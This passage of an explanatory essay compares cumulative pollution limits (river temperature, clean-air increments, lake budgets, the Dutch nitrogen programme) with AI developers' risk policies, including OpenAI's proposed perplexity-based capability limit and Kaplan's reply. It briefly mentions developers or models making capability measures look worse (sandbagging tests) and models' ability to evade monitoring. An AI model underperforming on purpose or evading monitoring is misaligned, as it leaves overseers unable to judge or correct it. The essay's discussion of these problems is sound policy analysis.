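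Invented numbers show how much these conditions matter. Suppose 100 people a year ask a well-protected model for help with an attack, and the model refuses them all. If 80 go to a competitor's model and 20 give up, the safeguards stop 20 attempts a year. Substitution is partial here, as it is in the coal market. Removing the safeguards would let those 20 people continue, even though the developer would be right that most of its refusals achieve nothing.

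The argument is much weaker for accidents, because the users who receive bad advice weren't looking for it. Suppose two chatbots each handle 10 million medical conversations a month. One gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and the other in 1 of every 100,000, for a total of 1,100 dangerous answers. If the safer developer relaxes to its competitor's standard, the total rises to 2,000, and all 900 additional dangerous answers go to the safer developer's own users.

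Loss of control is similar. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing loss of control, where adding a second model could double the probability. With five independent models, each with a 1% chance, the overall chance is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%. With four it is 3.9%, so a developer that held back its model would remove about a fifth of the risk, even if the other four developers carried on.

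The competitor baseline is thus most defensible for misuse, where a determined person can try other models. Accepting it for misuse would not justify applying it to everything a model does.

### OpenAI's conditions

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company could adjust its own requirements if another developer released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the levels that require special safeguards, without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

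Requiring each developer to stay safer than the other helps to some extent. If every developer followed this rule, no two could push each other into weaker safeguards, because each would have to remain safer than the other. But if one developer ignores the rule, the rest can still weaken their safeguards to just above its level. Suppose safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests at four companies and 60% at a fifth. All four could drop to 61% and still follow the rule.

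They would then have to rely on the condition about overall risk, which contains no number. A significant impact level is at least a published figure that someone can challenge in court. OpenAI decides for itself what counts as a meaningful increase, and Williams and colleagues found no explanation in developers' frameworks of how developers would decide this. Without a record of earlier adjustments, several developers could each approve a small increase without anyone adding up the total.

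### Anthropic's policy after the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic has changed its position more than once. Its first policy, in September 2023, mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version widened this to any case where a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The main promise still concerned Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

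Anthropic gave up the unilateral form of that promise in a rewrite on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explains the change by arguing that the total risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

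The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its own existing protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For the industry, it recommends, for example, that developers of the most powerful models show that even their own senior staff could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

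Some of what replaced the old commitment makes the marginal argument harder to use quietly. Anthropic must acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to what other developers' models already cause. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution, its published risk report must also cover:

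- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and how this affected its conclusion
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or making them more capable
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation

Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer", the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body set up to hold the company to its mission, must approve the report too. This is a real check, but Anthropic decides whether it applies, because a report that rates the industry-wide risk as low doesn't need the additional analysis.

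The policy also makes promises that depend on competitors. The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The promise to match a competitor's better safeguard is not limited to those models.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
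| Every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover a close race that includes one careless developer, which is the situation that prompted the rewrite. In such a race, Anthropic has no clear lead and can't say that all its competitors are safe. Anthropic (2026) clarified in the policy's April revision that it remains free to pause, but it has not promised to.

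### How the 2026 risk reports use the argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the new policy, considers both marginal and absolute risk. It defines marginal risk as what Anthropic's systems add to the risks from other developers' systems. More unusually, it defines absolute risk as the risk the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

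This is a useful question for a single developer to ask. The first company on the trout river could have asked what would happen if everyone built a plant like its own, and found that four such plants would warm the river to 20.6 °C. But the answer depends on the other plants being similar. If the other three each added 1.5 degrees instead of 0.9, the river would reach 17 + 0.9 + (3 × 1.5) = 22.4 °C. Similarly, a careful AI developer will underestimate the industry's risk if it assumes that everyone else is equally careful. Neither of Anthropic's two measures estimates the actual total.

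The February report rated the risk from sabotage by AI models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from new types of weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and staying in business let it do a number of potentially beneficial things. A developer that believes its absolute risk is low has little need to compare that risk with its competitors'. But Anthropic counts its influence on competitors as one of the benefits, so a comparison with them still enters the test on the benefit side.

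Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to 15 July, including one Anthropic did not intend to release. According to Mowshowitz, it again gives both marginal and absolute risk and again finds that Anthropic's work passes the cost-benefit test. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk, which includes sabotage, from very low to low because it had become less certain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

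The position changed on 10 November, when Anthropic said in a filing that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The threshold concerns a doubling of the pace at which AI improves. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

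The policy's next risk report is due by February 2027. If Anthropic rates the industry-wide risk as high and still wants to go ahead, it may have to rely openly on a marginal-risk argument, with the approval of its board and trust. If it rates the risk as low, its reasoning will deserve close scrutiny, because a higher rating would trigger these additional requirements.

### Would one developer's restraint achieve anything?

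The Bureau of Land Management argued that refusing coal leases would change nothing. Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that stopping could make the world less safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible developer publishes its safety methods and attracts staff who care about them, which pushes competitors to copy it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

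If Amodei is right, the relevant comparison is between a world with Anthropic and a world without it, and a developer could reduce total risk while building dangerous models itself. But nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, and stories about recruits can't show how large the benefit is. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence but also accelerates the field, and he thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall.

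That acceleration undermines the competitor baseline. Mowshowitz, drawing partly on the August report, lists several ways Anthropic speeds up its competitors: they train on its models' outputs, its research spreads, and its success attracts investment to the industry. Some of the risk from competitors' models is therefore an effect of Anthropic's own work, and subtracting all of it understates Anthropic's contribution. Canadian assessors avoid this mistake by counting the development a project would cause, such as housing for a mine's workers. An AI developer could likewise estimate how much sooner its competitors will release a comparable model because of its own release.

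Another objection is that every developer can make the same argument. Suppose three developers would each prefer to slow down, but each sees the other two continuing. Each concludes that stopping alone would be pointless, and each is right as long as the others reason the same way. Anthropic accepts this description, which is why it calls the situation a collective action problem and asks for regulation. The reply is fair, but asking for regulation requires a company to give up much less than slowing down would. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether a developer that asks for regulation would actually prefer to slow down.

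Critics made much the same complaint shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a statement that more than 1,000 people signed, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*). The signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause.

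Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a very high bar for stopping, because a developer could think safe AI is possible in principle and still be building it too fast, which is closer to what the critics allege. Amodei himself now argues for slowing down through legislation that would include speed limits, and he says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following it voluntarily.

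The case for the competitor baseline is much weaker for some kinds of restraint than for others, though both sides tend to treat restraint as a single decision. A developer that stops training new models for two years may well lose staff, customers and influence, but one that keeps its filter for questions about biological weapons loses very little, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's own policy reflects this by keeping those protections unconditional. The fear of losing influence therefore can't justify a clause that lets a developer drop a low-burden safeguard because a competitor lacks it.

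Developers also seem able to tolerate short delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic was holding back a model to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. OpenAI had earlier stopped its training runs for two weeks after its models caused a security incident, and Mowshowitz remarks drily that the United States did not lose to China as a result. Both cases are counterexamples to the claim that a developer can't wait a few weeks for better safeguards, though neither tests what would happen if one developer stopped for a year.

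## Setting a total limit and sharing it out

Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pause were each one company's decision about its own models. Neither company could check its plans against a limit for the whole industry, because nobody has set one. Environmental regulators, by contrast, sometimes decide how much pollution a river or a town's air can take in total, and then divide that amount among those who want to emit it.

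On the trout river, the regulator would start from the 20 °C at which the trout die out. The river reaches 17 °C in a normal summer, which leaves 3 degrees. If the regulator keeps back 0.3 degrees in case of error, the other 2.7 are enough for three plants that each add 0.9 degrees, or for four that each add 0.675. The fourth company could still build, but only if all four plants had better cooling, and the regulator would need to require that before approving the first.

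The 20 °C limit applies to the state of the river. Many environmental rules instead limit each source, for example by forbidding any plant to warm the river by more than 0.9 degrees. A source limit is easier to enforce, because an inspector can measure one outlet and knows whom to fine. But four plants that each warmed the river by the permitted 0.9 degrees would together kill the trout. The state limit protects the trout, but an inspector can't tell from a reading of 20.6 °C which plant should cut back. Sharing out a total is meant to combine both advantages by giving each source a limit and setting those limits so that their combined effect stays within the limit for the river.

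### Where the limit comes from

In the trout example everyone knows the threshold. If experiments could only place it somewhere between 19 and 21 °C, then with no safety margin, a regulator who assumed 19 °C could approve two plants of the original design, and one who assumed 21 °C could approve four. Which to assume depends on whether it would be worse to lose the trout or to refuse two plants that would have done no harm, and the experiments can't settle that.

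Like carbon dioxide, fine particles have no sharp threshold. They get deep into the lungs and cause some illness even at low concentrations, so any limit above zero accepts some harm. *Information* (Nelson, 2025), a legal scholar's chapter on what regulators need to know about cumulative problems, describes such limits as limits of "acceptable conditions". That term is better than "safe level" because somebody has to decide how much harm to accept.

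Regulators who can't find or agree on a threshold can instead decide how much worse present conditions may get. The United States did this for places where the air was still clean.

### Using up clean air in order of arrival

National standards limit how much pollution American outdoor air may contain. In the early 1970s, the EPA had no plan to stop the air in clean areas from deteriorating to those limits. The Sierra Club sued, and the courts told the agency to prevent this. Congress wrote the resulting programme, called "prevention of significant deterioration", into the Clean Air Act in 1977.

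The programme creates a local ceiling by adding a fixed allowance, called an increment, to a baseline. According to EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information*, the baseline is generally the pollutant's concentration in the air when the first company submits a complete permit application affecting the area. In October 2010, EPA set the annual increment for fine particles at 4 micrograms per cubic metre in most of the country, 1 in places such as large national parks, and 8 in areas that a state has chosen to open to more industry.

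Each applicant must show that its emissions, together with all other increases and reductions that count, won't break the national standard or use more than the increment. Suppose a town's air contains 4.5 micrograms when the first application arrives. Adding the increment of 4 gives a local ceiling of 8.5. Four companies then apply in turn. Their emissions figures are invented, and larger than most real factories would produce.

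| Applicant | Would add | Resulting concentration | Increment left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st factory | 1.8 | 6.3 | 2.2 | Approved |
| 2nd factory | 1.5 | 7.8 | 0.7 | Approved |
| 3rd factory | 0.6 | 8.4 | 0.1 | Approved |
| 4th factory | 0.4 | 8.8 | None | Refused |

The regulator refuses the fourth factory because the others came first, even though it is the cleanest of the four and the town would still meet the 2024 national standard of 9. Under this test, the first factory could have used all 4 micrograms, although a separate rule requires every large new source to use the "best available control technology". The fourth company could still get approval by cutting its own emissions or getting an existing factory to reduce, since reductions after the baseline date free up room under the limit.

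The programme does at least count the total, which ordinary impact assessment often fails to do. An assessor can't dismiss the third factory's 0.6 micrograms as minor without considering the total, although an applicant whose contribution is below the EPA's cut-offs for insignificance can usually skip the full calculation.

#### A baseline that depends on who applies

The baseline date is a weak point. Under the rules in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, the clock for fine particles could start at any time after 20 October 2011, whenever the first large source in an area submitted a complete application. Until then, growth in small sources goes into the baseline. (Large sources that began construction after 20 October 2010 use up the increment even if they came before the first application.)

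Suppose two neighbouring counties both had 4.0 micrograms in 2012. The first received an application that year, so its ceiling is 8.0. The second received none until 2026, by which time small workshops had raised the concentration to 4.8, so its ceiling is 8.8. The law's shifting baseline now allows the second county to have dirtier air than the first, only because no large company applied to build there sooner.

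Stensvaag (2005), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, says these baseline dates arise in a random and chaotic way. The EPA tried to set a single national date and failed. He also describes "do-overs", in which a state redraws an area's boundaries, erasing the old baseline so that a new one is set later. A fixed date for everyone would be fairer and harder to manipulate, but it would require measurements from places where nobody yet had a reason to take them.

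The increment is also hard to measure. An air monitor measures all the pollution in the air, including wildfire smoke and pollution from neighbouring states, while the increment covers only certain changes since the baseline. Applicants therefore use computer models to estimate how much of the increment is left. Stensvaag adds that an outsider would have to read tens of thousands of documents scattered around the country to learn how the programme works in practice.

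The increment makes no difference where the air is already fairly dirty. A town that starts at 7 micrograms could rise to 11 under the increment, but the national standard limits it to 9. When the EPA chose an increment of 4, the annual standard was 15, so the increment was the tighter limit wherever the baseline was below 11. With a standard of 9, the increment is the tighter limit only where the baseline is below 5.

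### A budget for a lake

American law treats water that is already too dirty differently. Under section 303(d) of the Clean Water Act, states list the rivers, lakes and bays that fail their quality standards, and then calculate how much of each pollutant the water could receive and still meet them. The result is a "total maximum daily load", and the state divides it as follows:

total load = Σ shares for point sources + Σ shares for diffuse sources + safety margin

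A point source discharges through an identifiable outlet, such as the pipe from a sewage works. Diffuse sources are spread over a wider area, such as fields where rain washes off fertiliser, and their share of the budget also covers natural background. The safety margin allows for uncertainty about how pollution affects the water. Some states include it by making cautious assumptions instead of setting aside a separate amount.

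Suppose a lake can take 1,000 kg of phosphorus a year without filling with algae.

| | Now | Share in the budget | Result if only point sources comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewage works and a factory | 400 kg | 300 kg | 300 kg |
| Farms and natural background | 1,000 kg | 600 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Safety margin | – | 100 kg | – |
| Total | 1,400 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,300 kg |

The state has direct power over only part of this budget. The Clean Water Act requires permits for point sources but exempts most runoff from fields, so the state can order the sewage works to cut its discharge but must usually persuade or pay the farmers to cut theirs. If the farmers do nothing, the lake receives 1,300 kg even when every permit holder complies. The state can't solve this by ordering further cuts at the sewage works, because the farms and natural background alone use up the lake's whole capacity.

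The largest of these budgets covers Chesapeake Bay, on the US east coast. In December 2010 the EPA limited the bay to 185.9 million pounds of nitrogen, 12.5 million pounds of phosphorus and 6.45 billion pounds of sediment a year. This meant cutting nitrogen by about a quarter, with the cut shared among six states and the District of Columbia. They were supposed to have all the measures in place by 2025. Upgrading sewage works reduced nitrogen a lot, but the region missed its nitrogen goal, mainly because runoff from farms and towns was much harder to reduce.

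A state may also give the sewage works a generous share because it assumes farmers will cut their pollution later. Before a state relaxes a permit on this basis, EPA guidance asks for "reasonable assurance" that the reductions from diffuse sources, such as farms, will happen. The Dutch government based a national programme on a similar assumption about future reductions, and a court stopped it.

### The Dutch nitrogen programme

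Dutch livestock give off ammonia, and traffic and industry emit nitrogen oxides. Both settle on heaths and bogs, where the extra nitrogen lets common grasses crowd out rarer plants. Ecologists use experiments and field surveys to estimate how much nitrogen each type of habitat can receive before it is at risk of damage. The Dutch state uses these estimates to set a "critical deposition value" for each type. For a living raised bog, the value was 500 moles (7 kg) of nitrogen per hectare a year, about a third of the country's average deposition.

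Many protected sites were therefore over their limit before the sharing began. An accountant would have said there was nothing to hand out. The *Programma Aanpak Stikstof*, which began in July 2015, found room in the future instead:

1. The government forecast how far nitrogen deposition would fall because of cleaner vehicles, new rules for farms and other measures. It also planned work to restore damaged habitats.
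2. It set aside part of the expected fall as "deposition room" for new projects.
3. A project that would add more than 1 mole per hectare a year to a protected site needed a permit, which used up some of this room. A project that would add between 0.05 and 1 mole usually needed only to notify the authorities, and anything smaller was exempt.

Small projects below a cut-off needed no permit, but the government still kept a running total of their contributions. It reserved some room for them at each site, and when they had used 95% of it, the cut-off dropped from 1 mole to 0.05. But the reserve was based on the same forecast as the rest of the system.

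As an example with invented numbers, suppose a heath can take 1,000 moles of deposition and receives 1,500. The government expects its measures to remove 200, so it permits new farms and roads that add 100. If the measures work as expected, deposition falls to 1,400, which is still too much but better than before. If they remove only 50, deposition rises to 1,550 (1,500 − 50 + 100), because the new farms and roads add their 100 whether or not the expected reductions happen.

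#### The ruling of May 2019

Environmental groups challenged permits issued under the programme. The deciding question was how certain authorities must be under Article 6(3) of the Habitats Directive before they approve a project. In November 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities may count the benefits of future measures only if those benefits are certain at the time of the assessment. On 29 May 2019 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, applied that test and ruled that authorities could not use the programme as the basis for permits.

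Permits that could no longer be appealed remained valid, but the government could not issue new ones under the programme. According to news reports, about 18,000 building and infrastructure projects were affected. In March 2020 the government cut the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 km/h, partly so that more housing could be built. Farmers drove tractors to The Hague in protest, angry that politicians were talking about cutting livestock numbers when farmers had followed the rules.

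The owners of a few thousand farms and other businesses had particularly good reason to be angry. They had expanded after only notifying the authorities, as the programme required, and the ruling meant they had needed a permit all along. The state promised to legalise the businesses within three years, by early 2025. It missed that deadline, and parliament extended it to 2028.

In 2021 Parliament exempted the building phase of projects because it considered construction emissions small and temporary, and because the government was working to reduce nitrogen overall. The Council of State rejected the exemption in November 2022, again because the promised reductions weren't certain. In January 2025 a court in The Hague ordered the state to bring half of the nitrogen-sensitive nature area below its critical value by the end of 2030, with a penalty of €10 million if it failed.

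Article 6(3), the main legal obstacle, was still in force in 2026. The European Commission plans to revise the directive in 2027, which could change that. A looser rule would make permits easier to issue but would not reduce the nitrogen falling on a bog.

The programme's critics seem too harsh when they treat the whole idea of sharing out a limit as discredited. The Netherlands had a detailed map of deposition, a common unit and a register of who had used what, and few countries have as much information about any cumulative effect. The government's mistake was to hand out part of each reduction before it had happened. If it had waited, the programme would have been slower and much less popular at the start, but farmers could have relied on their permits.

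### What a shared limit needs

The three schemes solve the same problem with different parts.

| | Clean-air increments | Water budgets | Dutch nitrogen programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Micrograms per cubic metre | Pounds or kilograms of a pollutant | Moles per hectare a year |
| Meter | Models of changes since the baseline | Readings at pipes, estimates for fields | A national model, supported by measurements |
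| Limit | Present conditions plus an allowance | What the water can take and still meet its standard | What each habitat can tolerate |
| Rule for shares | Order of arrival | A plan drawn up by the state or the EPA | Reserved portions, partly in order of arrival |
| Enforcer | The permitting authority | The permitting authority, for point sources only | Provinces and national government, checked by courts |

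A regulator can also get all five right and still let the total exceed the limit by overlooking some sources. Nelson sorts sources into activities that follow their permits, regulated activities that break the rules, activities that nobody regulates, and background stresses such as wildfires. Companies usually report their lawful emissions but won't report unlawful ones, so somebody else has to look for them. The regulator must subtract all four kinds from the total before promising anyone a share. If an illegal outlet already warms the trout river by 0.5 degrees, there are 2.5 degrees to share instead of 3.

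Nelson argues more broadly that rules should make people produce this information, not just use what already exists. The increment programme partly does this by requiring each applicant to model the other sources as well as its own.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

AI developers have begun to discuss a shared limit of their own. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

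OpenAI suggested perplexity as the unit, calling it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed this eight days earlier and published OpenAI's own figures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and there are N of them, then:

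loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model might give each one a probability of one in seven, for a perplexity of 7. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity for every developer's models.

Comparing perplexity across developers takes care because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens, with a loss of 2.0 per token, and another splits it into 200, with a loss of 2.5. Both have a total loss of 500 and predict the passage equally well, but their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens corrects for this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing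 proposal*, think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the leading companies.

The harder problem is that perplexity is measured after pretraining, when a model has learned from a large body of text, but before reinforcement learning teaches it to do things like solve problems and write code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have restricted hardly any of OpenAI's progress in that time, except for the larger GPT-4.5. It would restrict newer models, since the figures have improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

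#### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the supporting figures.

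| OpenAI model | Loss | General capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scores 22 points apart.

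Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might not notice a subtle change to the training data. The line between gaming the measure and choosing a different way to train may not be clear.

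The third drawback is that developers who can't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could carry a greater risk of models behaving in ways people don't intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Similarly, if a state limits only the waste that comes out of pipes, a factory may find it cheaper to spread its waste on a field.

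Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are more closely related to the danger, but they are harder to standardise, and a developer can train a model to do badly on a capability test too. Larsen and colleagues support the OpenAI proposal even without these additions, arguing that an imperfect standard can be improved once it exists. That is reasonable if developers treat the proposal as a first step, but adopting a perplexity limit would be a mistake if governments took it as proof that the problem was under control.

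Larsen and colleagues worry most that developers will save up discoveries. Research on better training methods would continue under the limit, and if someone relaxed or broke the limit, a company could use several months of discoveries at once. They would prefer to restrict that research as well. Without that restriction, the limit would still gain time, which could be valuable, but some of the delay would disappear when the limit ended.

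#### A limit on each source

Even a perfect measure of capability would describe only a single model. It is like a rule that no plant may warm the river by more than 0.9 degrees, rather than the 20 °C limit on the river's temperature. The safer of the two medical chatbots in the earlier example gave 100 dangerous answers a month. If its use grew tenfold, it would give 1,000, even though the model and its perplexity hadn't changed. The total would also be 1,000 if nine other developers released chatbots just like it.

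A source limit makes more sense for OpenAI's main concern than for medical advice. One sufficiently capable model could be enough for people to lose control, so the ability of the most capable model matters more than total use. A limit that every model meets would address much of the risk, although the number of models would still matter.

Giving every developer the same limit also avoids the argument over shares, and a developer that arrives late can build a model as capable as everyone else's. With a limit on the industry's total computing power, someone would have to decide how much to give OpenAI, its competitors, and companies that don't exist yet.

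OpenAI hasn't solved the problem of the unknown threshold, however. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI suggests that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but nobody knows what perplexity that corresponds to. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that no one predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

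Developers must show safeguards before passing a limit, which is the right order. The Dutch programme allocated deposition room before the expected reductions in deposition had happened. The requirement will work only if "show" means that the safeguards already exist and somebody independent has tested them. If developers could pass a limit because they expected better monitoring by the following year, they would be repeating the Dutch programme's mistake.

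### Sharing out requests to an online service

A true total limit would suit some of AI's smaller side effects. For example, the operator of the online service that 40 agents overloaded can treat its capacity of 1,000 requests a minute like a lake's phosphorus budget. If the operator keeps 100 as a safety margin and reserves 200 for human visitors, the remaining 700 give each agent 17.5 requests a minute. The agents will work more slowly than their users would like, but the service will stay up.

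All five parts are available here. The unit is a request, and the server already counts requests. The operator can find the limit by testing the system under load. A wrong estimate is reversible, unlike the death of a lake, because the operator can restart the service. The operator also enforces the limit and can refuse the 18th request in a minute. No one has to work out which company built an agent's model or what would have happened without that agent.

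The operator should give shares to customers rather than to agents, because if every agent gets an equal share, a customer can get ten shares by splitting one job among ten agents. When another customer arrives, the operator can divide the 700 again. This makes the existing customers' shares a little smaller, but it doesn't shut out the newcomer, as the clean-air increment did the fourth factory. Customers can also lend each other unused capacity, because it renews every minute.

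Diffuse sources remain a problem. An agent that pretends to be a person browsing the web will use up the 200 requests reserved for visitors, and the operator may not be able to tell it from a real visitor. The operator can monitor that reserve and cut the identified agents' shares when it runs low, but then honest customers lose capacity because of the disguised agents, just as a sewage works may have to cut its discharge because of pollution from farms. Requiring agents to identify themselves would be fairer, if the operator could enforce it.

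Curl's maintainers could likewise cap the number of reports they accept each month, although turning away an accurate report of a security flaw does more harm than refusing a request.

### Why youth hiring is different

Suppose a government tried to limit AI's total effect on young people's jobs by declaring that AI must not reduce their hiring in exposed occupations by more than 5%. Employers' payroll records would show how many young people they hired, but not how many more they would have hired without AI.

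The US study of payroll data shows how poor the available measurements are. Its most fully adjusted estimate for young workers' employment ranged from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 3. With an equally imprecise estimate for hiring, a regulator couldn't tell whether AI had far exceeded a 5% limit or done no harm. Developers would have released several new models by the time better data arrived.

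The 5% itself would be hard to defend. Nobody knows of a point at which a labour market collapses the way a trout population does, and some of the lost jobs might reappear in other occupations. The government would have to decide politically, not by measurement, how to weigh the losses against cheaper services and new kinds of work.

Sharing out the limit would be even harder than setting it. Each developer's share of relevant use is the most practical basis for dividing responsibility after the harm, but a much weaker basis for quotas. A quota would count an hour of use that helps a trainee learn the job the same as an hour that replaces the trainee. A developer that had used up its quota would have to refuse some customers without knowing whether this would lead to any extra hiring, since those customers could go to a competitor or leave the post empty. Companies can also run openly available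 models on their own computers, so much of the use would be out of reach, as farm runoff often is under a water pollution limit.

The government could still set a limit on the state of the labour market. For example, it might start paying employers to take on trainees if hiring of young people in exposed occupations fell 15% below its average for the previous ten years. Employment records would be enough to trigger the payments, without proof that AI was responsible. Sometimes the government would be responding to an ordinary recession, but young people would need the jobs then too. It would have to fix the ten-year period in advance, because an average that moved forward every year would be a shifting baseline.

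## Deciding who assesses, and checking the predictions

A government could use employment records it already keeps to trigger payments for trainees. For most cumulative effects, nobody has combined the records, and the law usually leaves the assessment to the project's proponent, which wants a permit and has no right to see its competitors' plans.

### Why proponents' assessments disappoint

Duinker and Greig, two Canadian specialists with about twenty years' experience of cumulative effects assessment, concluded in 2006 that the way Canada practised it did more harm than good. A chapter on cumulative effects could persuade the public that somebody was looking after the whole river when nobody was. They described six problems:

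1. Project studies have the wrong scope. They ask what one power plant does to the trout, but the trout's survival depends on everything in the river.
2. The proponent's aim is approval. Many companies care about the environment, but when money is tight they do what the regulator requires and stop there. They can also fairly ask why they should pay to study someone else's future plant.
3. Assessors rarely know the threshold. Finding one takes research over larger areas and longer periods than one company's study covers. Some assessors consult local people instead, which may show how much change people will accept but not when the fish will die out.
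4. Cumulative effects get a separate chapter at the end. If the project looks harmless alone, the assessor may never seriously consider what it would do in combination.
5. Many practitioners don't understand the subject well. They sort effects into types such as "additive" when they should be modelling how the trout respond to all the stresses at once. Duinker and Greig admit to having drawn up such a classification themselves.
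6. Assessors treat the future too narrowly. They often look only a few years ahead, at a few activities and one "most likely" course of events.

Training could improve the modelling and scenarios, but it wouldn't give a company access to a competitor's plans or a reason to look for unfavourable results.

Duinker and Greig drew on their own professional experience instead of a formal review, and they gave few examples. Baxter, Ross and Spaling provided firmer evidence for the same view in 2001, when they reviewed 12 Canadian cumulative assessments. They found inadequate scoping, analysis too much like that of an ordinary impact assessment, and weak follow-up. The sample is small, but the weak follow-up is a serious finding because without follow-up nobody learns whether the predictions were right.

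*Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment* (Blakley and Russell, 2019) reviewed 171 academic papers published between 2008 and 2018. The most common complaint was that people use the term without properly defining it or its principles. German law, for example, had no definition, and consultants there did not agree on one. Another common problem was that data either didn't exist or belonged to a company. One paper on wind farms said that getting enough information from rival developers was difficult or impossible.

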